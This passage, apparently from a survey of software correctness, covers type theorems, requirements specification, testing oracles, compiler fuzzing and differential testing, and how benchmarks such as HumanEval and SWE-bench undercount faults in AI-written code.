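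"Wrong" has a narrow meaning here. An accepted program never adds an integer to a truth value, for example, or uses an integer as a function. It may still run forever or return an incorrect list. Milner reported that the ML checker caught a significant proportion of programming errors in nearly two years of use, but his theorem does not guarantee that it will catch any particular mistake that makes a program do something its programmer didn't intend.

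He also gave an example of a useful program the checker rejects. It takes a function f and two values a and b, and returns the pair f(a), f(b). A programmer might want to use it to reverse a list of numbers and a list of words in one call. Nothing would go wrong when the program ran, but the checker requires a and b to have the same type.

Some types reveal much more about a function. Wadler (1989), in *Theorems for free!*, showed how to derive a theorem about a function from its type alone, without seeing its code. One of his examples is the type "list of X to list of X, for every X". A function of this type has to work on numbers, words or anything else, and it has no operation that it can apply to the elements themselves. All it can do is pick elements by their position, then rearrange, repeat or drop them. Many different functions fit that description:

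| Function | Result for [5, 3, 3, 8] |
|---|---|
| Return the list unchanged | [5, 3, 3, 8] |
| Reverse it | [8, 3, 3, 5] |
| Drop the first element | [3, 3, 8] |
| Keep every second element, beginning with the first | [5, 3] |
| Repeat each element | [5, 5, 3, 3, 3, 3, 8, 8] |
| Return an empty list | [] |

Let a be any function that converts one element into another, and let a* apply it to every element of a list. Wadler's theorem for this type is that every such function r satisfies a*(r(xs)) = r(a*(xs)), so converting the elements before applying r gives the same result as converting them afterward. *Theorems for free for the unenlightened* gives the example that if a function of this type turns "schooled" into "shoe", it must turn "SCHOOLED" into "SHOE".

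A function whose behavior depends on the elements' values cannot have this type. Suppose r removes odd numbers and a adds 1. Removing the odd numbers from [1, 2, 3] leaves [2], and adding 1 then gives [3]. Adding 1 first gives [2, 3, 4], and removing the odd numbers then leaves [2, 4]. The results differ, so removing odd numbers requires a more specific type, such as list of integers to list of integers.

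The type also excludes both readings of "remove duplicates", because their results depend on whether a* is applied before or after the function. Suppose a turns every number into 0. Given [1, 2], both functions return [1, 2], which a* then turns into [0, 0]. If a* is applied first, the input becomes [0, 0], and `keep_one` returns [0] while `drop_repeated` returns an empty list.

A function that removes duplicates therefore needs a way to compare elements, which it can take as an extra input. Wadler points out that a sorting function then has the same type as one that removes adjacent duplicates, which turns [1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1] into [1, 2, 1]. Both satisfy the same theorem. Suitable versions of `keep_one` and `drop_repeated` also have that type, so a programmer who sees only the type can't tell which of the four functions it belongs to.

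For functions without the comparison, Wadler's theorem makes testing much more powerful. If such a function turns [1, 2, 3] into [3, 2, 1], it must reverse every list of three elements, whatever they are. But there are infinitely many other lengths to test, and the tester still has to know whether the user wanted the list reversed.

Whether the theorem holds depends on the programming language. Wadler derived it for a language without unrestricted recursion, and it needs extra conditions if programs can loop forever. It fails in Python, where a program can compare any two values with `==` and so can find duplicates in a list whatever the type of its elements.

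### When a type becomes a specification

In some languages a type can refer to particular values, which makes it a dependent type. In Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, a sorting function for natural numbers can have this type:

```lean
(xs : List Nat) → { ys : List Nat // ys.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ ys.Perm xs }
```

A function of this type takes a list `xs` and returns a list `ys` with a proof that no element of `ys` is larger than any element after it and that `ys` is a permutation of `xs` (the same elements, each appearing the same number of times). Both conditions are needed, because a function could meet the second alone by returning its input unchanged, or the first alone by always returning an empty list. Together they leave exactly one acceptable output for each input. Lean's type checker can enforce them despite Rice's theorem because the programmer has to supply the proof.

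The type now fully specifies the result, and somebody had to choose it. *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the online textbook Software Foundations on verified programs, defines a correct sorting algorithm by the same two conditions. A user may want something else. Someone who asks for a sorted list of the towns where customers live probably wants each town once, but a permutation keeps every repetition. Someone sorting file names may expect "file2" to come before "file10", but the usual alphabetical comparison puts "file10" first.

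Princeton University's *Insertion Sort*, a course version of the chapter, warns students that "you can't prove that you have the right specification". As a precaution, it gives two definitions of "sorted". Trying to prove them equivalent could expose a slip in one of them, but it would not help a user who wanted the largest number first, because both definitions assume ascending order.

### Specifications and the world they assume

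The user of a sorting function wants the list that it returns. The owner of a lift wants the car to stop level with the floor, but the control program can only switch a motor and read some sensors. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, set out a way to connect what such a program does with what the customer wants. It has three parts:

- The requirement, R, is a condition in the world that the customer wants to be true.
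- The domain assumptions, D, describe how the world behaves whatever the program does. (Jackson writes E for these.)
- The specification, S, describes what the machine must do at the points where it meets the world, such as the motor switch and the sensors.

The three must satisfy D, S ⊢ R, meaning that the requirement follows logically from the assumptions and the specification, with no further knowledge of the world. A specification must also be directly implementable, according to the definitions that the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* takes from a paper Jackson wrote with Pamela Zave the same year. Zave writes that their framework makes it possible to determine exactly when requirements work is complete.

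In Jackson's lift, a sensor turns on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below a floor. When the motor switches off, the car rises another 8 inches. If the machine switches off the motor as soon as the sensor turns on, the car will stop a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the customer accepts a stop within half an inch of the floor, the assumptions and the specification together imply the requirement.

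Suppose the brakes wear out and the car rises 12 inches instead of 8. It will stop 3.75 inches above the floor, and passengers may trip. The program still meets its specification, and any proof that it does is still valid, but an assumption about the brakes is now false. A proof checker can confirm that R follows from D and S, but someone has to measure the lift to find out whether D is true, and ask the customer whether R is what they want.

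Sometimes no program could satisfy the requirement. A customer might want the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Jackson points out that ordinary lift equipment can't identify individual passengers, so the customer would have to change the lift itself.

Precise statements about the world are also harder to write than precise statements about a machine. A keyboard's circuits determine whether someone has pressed a key. The word "flight" is less precise, even though airline staff use it every day. Jackson asks whether a cancelled flight is still a flight, and whether one flight can have two legs flown by different planes. Whoever specifies an airline's software has to answer such questions before anyone can prove that the software meets the specification.

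### The two-gap framework

Krentsel and colleagues apply a similar division to AI agents that revise a program until it passes a check. They use six symbols, illustrated here with the lift:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the lift example |
|---|---|---|
| I | What the stakeholders want | Safe, level stops |
| R | The recorded requirements | Stop within half an inch of the floor |
| W | The real world in which the program runs | The lift, with its worn brakes |
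| M | The model of that world used in checking | A car that rises 8 inches after the motor stops |
| P | The program and its configuration | The lift's control software |
| E | The evaluator, such as tests or a proof | A simulation of the lift |

An agent changes P until E(P, R, M) = pass, while R, M and E stay the same. The stakeholders need P to satisfy I in W, but because of three gaps, P can pass without doing so.

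The evaluation gap exists when E accepts a program that violates R under conditions M includes, as when the 64-bit adder fails on a pair of numbers no one tested. For fixed R and M, a sound proof closes this gap if the proof checker works. Rice's theorem rules out only an automatic method that settles the question for every program.

The requirement gap lies between R and I. It can arise because the requirements omit something, are ambiguous, conflict with each other or go out of date. For example, the requirement "put and get values" leaves open whether a store must keep its values after a crash. Another set of requirements might include both very fast responses and encryption of every request, with no indication of which matters more when the program can't do both.

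The model gap lies between M and W. A proof that data will survive a crash may wrongly assume that a disk has saved everything it was told to save. A test may use a simulated online service that, unlike the real one, accepts unlimited requests. The world can also change after an accurate check. In one of Krentsel and colleagues' examples, a program runs correctly on a graphics processor until a driver update leaves the program with too little memory.

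### Why the gaps are hard to close

Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open and changing world, nobody can generally certify that either the requirement gap or the model gap has closed. They consider two ways of trying to certify this for the requirement gap.

One approach is to record the stakeholders' judgment of everything the program might do. But people find it easier to judge a concrete result than to state the rule behind their judgment, and often discover what they want only when they see the program working. Recording every judgment would also require describing every relevant condition in the world, which would mean closing the model gap.

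The other is to build a substitute for the stakeholders that predicts their judgments. A substitute that learns from past judgments may match all of them and still be wrong about a new case. Specifying the substitute exactly instead would require capturing how people apply unstated knowledge, deal with unfamiliar situations and change their minds.

The main difficulty with the model gap is that nobody can discover what M leaves out by reasoning within M. Adding detail produces a larger model that has the same problem. Testing in the real world avoids the model but covers only some conditions, and large failures or security breaches are too costly or dangerous to stage for every test. Future conditions may also differ from present ones.

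They make an exception for tasks with explicit bounds. Their example is an 8-bit adder whose users want only that it output (x + y) mod 256 for every pair of inputs, under fixed rules of logic. Sums above 255 therefore start again from 0. The requirements can state this behaviour exactly, and the model can include all 65,536 pairs, so both gaps can close, but only for that property. If the users also care about speed, power consumption or behaviour at high temperatures, the requirements and the model must cover those too.

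Other tasks come close to this. When a computer checks a mathematical proof, the result depends only on the formal system, although someone may have translated the original conjecture wrongly. When an agent only has to make an existing program faster, the old program records many decisions about what users want. But it may also contain bugs, and comparing the two programs on test inputs doesn't show whether they agree on untested ones.

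### How much of this is proof

Rice, Milner and Wadler proved theorems from exact definitions. Krentsel and colleagues give arguments rather than proofs, and their framework has no formal definitions of words such as "open" and "generally".

The argument about the model gap is close to a proof. Nobody can deduce from a lift's documentation alone that the documentation is up to date. But nobody can deduce any claim about the physical world from documents alone, including the claim that a bridge will carry its traffic, and engineers can still have good grounds for confidence in a bridge. The argument rules out certainty, but it doesn't show that the gap is large or likely to cause harm in a particular program.

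Part of the argument about the requirement gap is also strict logic, because a finite number of judgments always fits more than one rule. For example, a user who approves the output [1, 2, 3] for the input [1, 2, 3] has not revealed what should happen to a repeated 2. Yet a substitute that agreed with the user in a thousand randomly chosen cases would probably agree in most other cases chosen the same way, for the same reason that random tests are informative about an adder. The claims that people can't state everything they want and that they change their minds are observations about people, and are more convincing for a large system than for a ten-line function.

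The conclusion also depends partly on a definition. In the framework, intent has no authoritative written form, and any statement of it counts as part of R, so nobody can compare R with I by comparing two documents. If a customer agreed in advance to accept whatever a written standard requires, as the users of FrodoKEM more or less do, much of the requirement gap would disappear.

The adder exception also depends on an assumption about the user. Hoare listed three things a computer might do when a result is too large: produce no result, return the largest number it can represent, or start again from 0. For 200 + 100, an 8-bit adder returns 255 under the second rule and 44 under the third. If the numbers are the brightness of points in a photograph, someone editing the picture would want 255, because 44 turns a bright spot dark. The two rules give different answers for 32,640 of the 65,536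 pairs of inputs. A tester who assumed the wrong rule could try every pair, find no failures and deliver an adder that is wrong for almost half of them. Asking the user what should happen above 255 would settle all 32,640 cases.

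## Faults that can be found without asking what the code is for

Testers can recognize many faults without knowing what the user wants. If the adder crashes on 2 + 2, a tester knows that is a fault, but has to ask the user what should happen above 255. Testers have found well over a thousand faults like the crash in widely used compilers and operating systems without asking what any particular user wanted.

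Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, sort test oracles into four classes:

- A specified oracle is a formal specification, such as the postcondition that no number appears twice in the result.
- A derived oracle comes from something else that already exists, such as an older version of the program, its documentation or a record of earlier runs.
- An implicit oracle is a general rule, such as the rule against crashing.
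- A human oracle is a person who looks at the output and decides, usually because no automatic oracle is available.

An oracle is sound if it accepts only correct outputs, and complete if it accepts every correct output. The rule against crashing is far from sound, because it accepts any wrong output the program produces without crashing.

### How many bugs a type checker would catch

JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, doesn't require programmers to declare types, and it lets a program add a number to a piece of text. For example, `3 + "0"` gives the text "30". Microsoft's TypeScript and Facebook's Flow let programmers add type annotations and then check the code against them.

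Gao, Bird and Barr (2017), in *To Type or Not to Type*, measured how many real bugs these two checkers would have caught. They randomly sampled 400 fixed bugs from public JavaScript projects on GitHub. For each bug, they read the bug report and the fix, and went back to the version just before the fix. They then added type annotations to the code that the fix changed and ran the checkers to see whether either reported an error there.

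Flow and TypeScript each caught 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.5% to 18.5%. They caught mostly the same bugs, 63 in total. The share depends on how strict the checker is. TypeScript 2.0 came out during the study with an option that makes programmers handle missing values, and it caught 22 bugs that version 1.8 would have missed.

The 15% figure probably understates how many bugs type checkers catch, because these bugs had reached a public repository. A programmer who uses a type checker every day fixes many mistakes before anyone else sees them. But Gao and colleagues had read the fix before writing the annotations, an advantage the original programmers lacked.

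One example from Gao and colleagues is a function `addNumbers(x, y)` that returns `x + y`. A programmer calls it with 3 and "0" and gets "30". JavaScript allows this, and it would be the right result for a function that joins pieces of text. Flow and TypeScript report an error only after somebody declares that x and y must be numbers, and Gao and colleagues learned the intended types from the bug's fix. A type annotation is a small specification that records part of what the programmer wants. Both checkers can find some mistakes without annotations, such as the use of a variable that doesn't exist.

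Neither checker caught the other 337 bugs. Gao and colleagues put 55% of those in a general category for code that didn't do what its specification required. Related mistakes, such as wrong conditions, bring the share to 78%. The next largest group was text with the wrong content, such as a mistaken web address, which has the same type as a correct one.

### Crashes and memory errors

Fuzzing is an automated search for crashes. A tool generates random inputs, runs the program on each one and saves any input that causes a crash. The inputs can be random because, as Barr and colleagues point out, crashing is usually wrong whatever the input.

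Some faults in C programs don't cause a crash when they occur. A program that writes past the end of an array may overwrite another variable and keep running, and the damage may appear much later or never. A memory-error detector checks each use of memory and stops the program at the first invalid use, so a fuzzer can detect the fault. Other tools report memory leaks, which are blocks of memory that a program can no longer reach but hasn't released.

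In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with Csmith, a tool they built to generate random C programs. In one experiment, they compiled a million of these programs with successive versions of GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers. Each compiler's crash rate fell at least a thousandfold across these versions. But developers had been fixing the bugs that Yang and colleagues reported, so the newer versions had an advantage on programs of this kind.

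Many of the crashes came from assertions the compilers' developers had put in their code. A fuzzer can therefore find more faults in a program whose developers have recorded more of what they intended. Yang and colleagues also point out that compiler writers could reduce the crash rate to zero by deleting all the error messages and always reporting success.

Some crashes are deliberate, like the ones that assertions cause. The kernel, the central part of an operating system, checks for conditions that should be impossible. For example, it checks that the process a processor runs when it has nothing else to do exists. If that process is missing, the kernel calls the function `panic`, which restarts the computer.

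These deliberate crashes caused false alarms in a bug-finding tool that Engler, Chen and colleagues (2001) describe in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*. The tool looked for code that uses data after finding it missing, and it flagged the line after the call to `panic`, even though that line can't run because the computer has already restarted. Engler and colleagues added 16 lines to make their tools ignore code after a deliberate crash, which removed hundreds of false alarms.

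Removing a crash can also make a program worse. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), a blog post from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a case in Vendetect, a tool that looks for code copied from one project into another. The tool crashed on one developer's files, and the developer asked Anthropic's AI model Claude for help. Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself and rewrote that function. The crash disappeared, but the tool's output was empty and its unit tests failed.

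The original function had been fine. The developer's project contained two files whose names differed only in capital letters, which his or her Mac treated as the same, and Vendetect had correctly passed on the resulting error. Judged only by crashes, as some fuzzers would judge it, Claude's version would have been better. The unit tests exposed the mistake because somebody had written down what the tool should find.

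### Comparing compilers with one another

A compiler can also fail silently, by translating a valid program into one that does something else. Differential testing, which compares programs in the way that Weyuker's pseudo-oracle does, can reveal this kind of fault. With Csmith, it works like this:

1. Csmith writes a random C program that prints a checksum, a number computed from the final values of its variables.
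2. Several compilers translate the program.
3. The tester runs all the translations and compares the checksums.
4. If one checksum differs from the majority, the compiler that produced it probably has a bug, and a person investigates.

In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which is enough to hold up a release. Every compiler in the study crashed on some valid programs and compiled others incorrectly without warning. For example, when a version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux compiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, the function returned true.

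The vote could go wrong if compilers shared a mistake, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suggest this is because compilers represent programs internally in very different ways. Other software may not be so varied. They cite an earlier experiment in which Knight and Leveson found many shared errors in independently written programs.

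The vote is also meaningful only because all the compilers implement the same specification, the C standard. The 1999 version lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, after which a compiled program may do anything. In another 52 cases, the compiler may choose between several results. Csmith has to avoid generating programs whose output depends on any of these, or it would report differences that aren't faults. Most of its complexity comes from this requirement.

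Integer overflow, as in Adobe's `add_one` example, is one kind of undefined behaviour. Yang and colleagues report that GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler all treated `(x+1) > x` as true for every x, yet computed the largest integer plus 1 as the smallest integer. A programmer who relied on the second result might well call the first a bug, but the compiler's developers could reply that the standard permits both. As with FrodoKEM, the testers could consult a standard instead of asking users.

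### What Csmith found in a verified compiler

Yang and colleagues also tested CompCert, a C compiler whose developers had written a machine-checked proof that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. They found six wrong-code bugs in its front end, which reads the C program and prepares it for translation. The proof did not cover the front end. One of the bugs made the compiled program treat -1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1.

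Two more bugs came from a gap in CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. The description left out the 16-bit limit on a certain number in an instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction with a number that was too large. The assembler, the tool that handles the compiler's output, rejected such instructions, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would.

The middle part of a compiler rearranges programs to make them faster. Yang and colleagues found bugs there in every other compiler they tested, but found none in CompCert in about six years of processor time. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only one they tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code bugs. CompCert's main developer had responded to earlier bug reports partly by extending its correctness proof to more of the front end.

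This is strong evidence that proof works when people already agree on the specification. A C compiler is unusually well suited to proof because the C standard defines what most C programs mean, and users mainly want the compiler to preserve that meaning.

### When a reference program leaves a choice open

A translation from one programming language to another might seem to need no further information about intent, because the original program shows what the new one should do. Trail of Bits tested this with a very short C function:

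```c
int increment(int n) {
    return n + 1;
}
```

Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 all gave the same Python translation:

```python
def increment(n: int) -> int:
    return n + 1
```

On most computers, the largest value of a C `int` is 2,147,483,647. Given that number, the Python function returns 2,147,483,648, because Python's integers can grow as large as memory allows. For the C function, the C standard leaves the result undefined. The C programmer may have known that n would never get that large, or may have noticed that their compiler made the result wrap around to a negative number and relied on this elsewhere. Trail of Bits argues that nobody can translate the function exactly without knowing which.

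The Python version agrees with the C version on every input for which C defines a result, so it is a correct translation by the C standard. It is wrong only if the programmer was relying on what one compiler did with the other inputs. The post's claim that the translation changed the function's meaning is therefore debatable.

Differential testing with random inputs would probably miss the difference between the two programs, because a randomly chosen 32-bit integer has about one chance in 4.3 billion of being the largest one. A tester who tried that number deliberately would see the programs disagree, but still wouldn't know whether the programmer wanted the number to wrap around. A vote among the three AI models would not help either, because they all wrote the same function.

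### Comparing a program's results with each other

Metamorphic testing compares one program's results on related inputs, so unlike differential testing, it doesn't need a second program. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program p that computes e^x. A tester who doesn't know the value of e^0.3 can still check that p(0.3) × p(-0.3) equals 1, allowing for rounding, because e^0.3 × e^-0.3 = 1.

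Le, Afshari and Su (2014), in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, used the same idea to test compilers. The input to a compiler is a program, and they created related programs by deleting code that doesn't run. A small Python function shows why this works:

```python
def f(n):
    if n < 0:
        n = -n
    return n + 1
```

When n is 5, the line `n = -n` doesn't run. Replacing it with `pass`, which does nothing, would change the result for -5 but not for 5. A compiler has to translate both versions correctly for every input, and it may optimise them differently. If the two compiled versions give different results for 5, the compiler has a bug.

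Suppose a program P and its variant Q give the same result for every input i in a set I. A compiler C is faulty if C(P)(i) ≠ C(Q)(i) for some i in I. Le and colleagues built a tool called Orion that makes such variants by running a program on some inputs, recording which statements ran, and randomly deleting some of those that did not.

One of the programs Orion started from came from GCC's test suite. It passes some data to a function, which checks ten values and stops the program if any of them is wrong. All ten are right, so Orion could delete the stopping instruction from five of the checks without affecting the result. The function was then short enough for Clang, the LLVM project's C compiler, to copy it into the code that calls it. Two of Clang's optimisations then interfered with each other, and the compiled program no longer set up the data properly.

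In eleven months, Le and colleagues reported 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, and developers had fixed more than 100 of them by the time the paper came out. Most made the compiler silently produce wrong code rather than crash. Like Yang and colleagues, they found a few problems in CompCert's front end and none in its verified parts. Their project page at UC Davis later listed 1,602 bugs in GCC and LLVM, 1,007 of them fixed.

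Somebody still has to know which relation should hold. For a compiler, the rules of the language determine it. For a function that removes duplicates, a tester might propose that joining a list to a copy of itself should not change the result. `keep_one` passes this test because it returns [1, 2, 3] for both [1, 2, 3] and [1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3]. `drop_repeated` fails because every number in the longer list occurs at least twice, so it returns an empty list. The tester who chooses this relation is therefore also choosing an interpretation of "remove duplicates".

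A more cautious tester could require only that shuffling the input does not change which numbers come back. This requirement is reasonable under either interpretation, but `keep_one`, `drop_repeated` and even a function that just runs `return numbers` all meet it.

### Inferring rules from the code

Engler and colleagues looked for mistakes in the operating systems Linux and OpenBSD, whose developers had written down few of the rules their code was supposed to follow. They searched for contradictions and departures from common habits in the code.

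One Linux device driver contained a contradiction. It tested whether a pointer named `card` was null, meaning that it pointed to nothing, and if so printed an error message that included the card's number, which it tried to read through the same pointer. The test was needed only if `card` could be null, but in that case the message couldn't work. The code must therefore have been wrong, whatever the driver was for. Checkers for this and similar contradictions found 205 bugs in one version of Linux, with 40 false alarms.

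Habits provide weaker evidence. If code that calls one function goes on to call another in 999 cases out of 1,000, the remaining case is probably a mistake. If the two functions appear together once, it may be a coincidence. Engler and colleagues ranked possible errors with the formula

z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of places where a rule could apply, e is the number of places that follow it, and p₀ is an expected share, which they usually set to 0.9. A rule that holds in 999 of 1,000 places scores about 10.4, while one that holds in 3 of 4 scores -1. They inspected the exceptions to the highest-scoring rules first and stopped when too many turned out to be false alarms.

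Engler and colleagues searched Linux and OpenBSD for functions whose callers usually check whether the call has failed, and then looked for callers that didn't check. They found 195 bugs this way, with 37 false alarms. They were not kernel developers and acknowledged that they could be fooled by code that only looked wrong. But they sent almost all of their findings to the kernels' maintainers, and many led to fixes.

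The method is based on the assumption that what programmers commonly do is what they intend to do. As Engler and colleagues put it, "Programmers are usually right." But programmers also copy each other's mistakes. In Linux, the same piece of code, which used a pointer before testing whether it was null, appeared in twenty places. The search for contradictions still caught the mistake, but a checker that relied only on common habits would have counted each copy as evidence that the code was right.

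Searching for contradictions also requires an assumption about intent, though a very safe one. Engler and colleagues note that using a pointer implies that the programmer thinks it isn't null, but only if the programmer wants safe code.

*Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) introduced Daikon, a tool that infers invariants, or rules a program appears to follow, by running the program instead of reading it. Daikon starts with a large collection of possible invariants, runs the program on a set of tests, discards every invariant that a test violates and reports the rest. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) gives examples such as a variable that is never zero or always stays within a certain range. A developer who changes the program can check whether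 the reported invariants still hold.

The results depend on the tests. If no test list for `keep_one` contains repeated numbers, the output always equals the input, and a tool like Daikon could report this as a rule, or invariant. A person who knows what the function is for would reject it, but Barr and colleagues describe a study in which people misclassified half of the incorrect invariants that Daikon had inferred from a set of Java programs. Even an accurate invariant describes only what the program does now, which may be a mistake or something a developer has good reason to change.

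### Using AI models to find faults

In 2026, researchers and developers are using AI models to write the tests for some of these methods. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* is a study of PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models. PyTorch can run a program's operations one at a time (eager mode) or compile the program first to make it faster. Both should give the same results.

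*Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (2026) identified the root causes of known bugs in the compiler. The researchers described each cause to GPT-5, an OpenAI model, and asked it for short new programs that might fail for the same reason in different situations, with assertions to compare the results of the two modes. They then ran the programs on a recent version of PyTorch. Yang and colleagues had to tune 80 probabilities by hand to make Csmith generate suitable programs, whereas GPT-5 can work from a description in English.

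The AI model makes it easier to produce tests, but the oracle is still a comparison between two ways of running the same program.

AI models can also derive an oracle from what people have written about a program. An article from the publisher O'Reilly (2026) describes the Quality Playbook, a set of instructions that directs an AI coding tool to work out a project's requirements before it looks for bugs. The article's author tried it on Gson, Google's Java library for reading and writing JSON, a common data format. The tool drew on users' reports about how Gson handled null values, some of them ten years old, and found that Gson accepted duplicate keys if the first value was null, although it was supposed to reject them. Gson's maintainers merged the author's fix.

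The article seems too pessimistic in suggesting that perhaps no analysis of the code alone could have found this bug. Gson already rejected a repeated key when its first value was not null, and changing that value from 1 to null should not affect whether the library accepts the repetition. A metamorphic test that made this change could have exposed the inconsistency. The users' reports made it much easier to know where to look, and were also evidence that people cared.

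### Faults that these methods miss

Each method can find certain faults and miss others that are just as serious for the user:

| Method | A fault it can find | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Type checking | Adding a number to a piece of text | Adding two numbers instead of subtracting them |
| Fuzzing with a memory-error detector | Writing past the end of an array | Writing the wrong number inside the array |
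| Differential testing | One compiler disagrees with the others | All the compilers misread the standard in the same way |
| Metamorphic testing with p(x) × p(-x) = 1 | A program for e^x that is wrong only for negative numbers | A program that computes 2^x instead of e^x |
| Inferring rules from habits | One of twenty similar functions lacks a permission check | None of the twenty has a permission check |

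It is unclear how common the missed faults are. The O'Reilly article's claim that about half of all security bugs are invisible to tools that only analyse code rests largely on a 2006 book by Gary McGraw, who divided security defects about equally between coding errors and design flaws. The article also cites a 2024 study by Charoenwet and colleagues, who ran five analysis tools on 815 code changes that had contributed to vulnerabilities. The tools gave no warning for 22% of the changes. But 76% of their warnings about vulnerable functions were unrelated to the vulnerability, so they may have missed the vulnerability in some of the other 78% too. Neither the estimate of half nor the 22% figure shows how many faults such tools could never find.

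The article's main example of a design flaw is a web service that lets any logged-in user delete other people's data, because nobody wrote down that only administrators may do so. Engler and colleagues included security checks among the rules that a tool could infer from programmers' habits. A missing administrator check will stand out if most of the service's other deletion functions have one. If none of them do, the code contains no sign that anything is missing, and the users of a shared shopping list, for example, might want to be able to delete each other's entries.

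The article also describes an app that its author had Claude Code, an AI agent, build to show when to leave home for the bus. The app ran without errors and correctly predicted when the next bus would arrive, but the agent had chosen the wrong stop, so the bus was going in the opposite direction. A tester who compared the app's predictions with the transit authority's data for that stop would have found that they matched. To notice the fault, the tester would have needed to know where the author was going.

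## Experiments that add tests to code already marked correct

A tester who knew where the bus app's author was going could have written a test that expected the right stop. Each expected output records what somebody wants in one case, so a set of tests captures part of the user's intent. Researchers can estimate how much it leaves out by adding tests for programs that have already passed and counting how many then fail. Most of this research uses HumanEval and SWE-bench, two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models).

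### How HumanEval and SWE-bench grade code

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short, hand-written Python problems. The "remove duplicates" example comes from this set. The model receives a function's name, its inputs and a description in English, and writes the rest. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, and the function counts as correct if it passes all of them. Researchers had often scored code by how closely its text resembled a reference solution, but two programs can do the same thing and look different. Chen and colleagues preferred tests partly because developers judge code that way.

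A model may write a different program each time it tries, so HumanEval scores use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes. If the model writes n programs for a problem and c of them pass, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. For example, if two of five programs pass, there are ten ways to choose a pair, and three of the pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 0.7. The model's score is the average over all the problems. Codex, an OpenAI model, scored 28.8% with one program per problem. With 100 programs per problem, at least one passed for 70.2% of the problems, but a user without the tests would not know which of the hundred to keep.

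SWE-bench uses problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects and that developers later fixed. An AI agent receives the report and the project's code, and has to write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two sets of tests that grade the patch:

- The FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch solves the reported problem.
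- The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the patch breaks anything else.

The agent sees neither set of tests, and its patch must pass both. OpenAI had 93 developers look for tasks with vague reports or with tests for behavior that isn't in the report. It kept 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

### EvalPlus and the faulty reference solutions

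Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built a tool called EvalPlus to test HumanEval solutions more thoroughly. It works in four steps:

1. ChatGPT reads a problem's reference solution and some of its existing test inputs, and proposes about 30 new ones.
2. EvalPlus makes many more inputs by altering these according to their type. It adds 1 to a number, for example, or repeats an item in a list.
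3. The reference solution runs on each input to produce the expected output.
4. The model's program fails if any of its outputs differ.

Liu and colleagues used differential testing, comparing each program's output with that of a reference solution. They raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6, by their count, to 764. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two freely available models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests scored higher than it with the added tests.

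In one problem, the program must return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorted these elements but then put them into a Python set, which doesn't keep them in order. It passed the original tests but failed an added one in which both lists were [6, 8, 1]. The program is wrong on any reading of the description, which specifies a sorted result.

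Other descriptions don't say what should happen with unusual inputs, such as a negative number. Liu and colleagues wrote preconditions, such as `assert n > 0`, for 83 of the 164 problems and discarded inputs that violated them. This removed many cases where two programs could differ without either being wrong. It also meant Liu and colleagues decided which inputs didn't matter, and a user might have disagreed.

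The choice of tests mattered much more than the number. Liu and colleagues selected about 16 of the 764 tests per problem, and GPT-4 scored 78.0% on them, nearly as low as on the full set. When they selected tests only to run every branch of the reference solution, GPT-4 scored 86.0%. A test can run a line of code without exposing what the line gets wrong. When they selected tests that had caught other models' wrong programs, GPT-4 scored 78.7%.

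Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, or 11%. Ten had wrong logic, five mishandled cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One was supposed to check whether a date is valid, and contained this:

```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python groups `and` before `or`, so the condition is true whenever the day is greater than 30, whatever the month. The function therefore rejected 31 December 1999. None of the original tests exposed the mistake. Liu and colleagues found it by rewriting the reference solutions and comparing the old and new versions. If they had used the old solution for the expected outputs, a correct program would have failed every added test with a valid date on the 31st.

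### Issues that SWE-bench counts as solved

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) similarly examined 877 patches from three AI agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench had run only the test files that developers changed while fixing each issue, so Wang and colleagues ran the rest of each project's tests. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed at least one test that the developers' own patch passed. These failures are almost certainly errors, because the project's maintainers wrote the tests and Wang and colleagues excluded failures that concerned only coding style.

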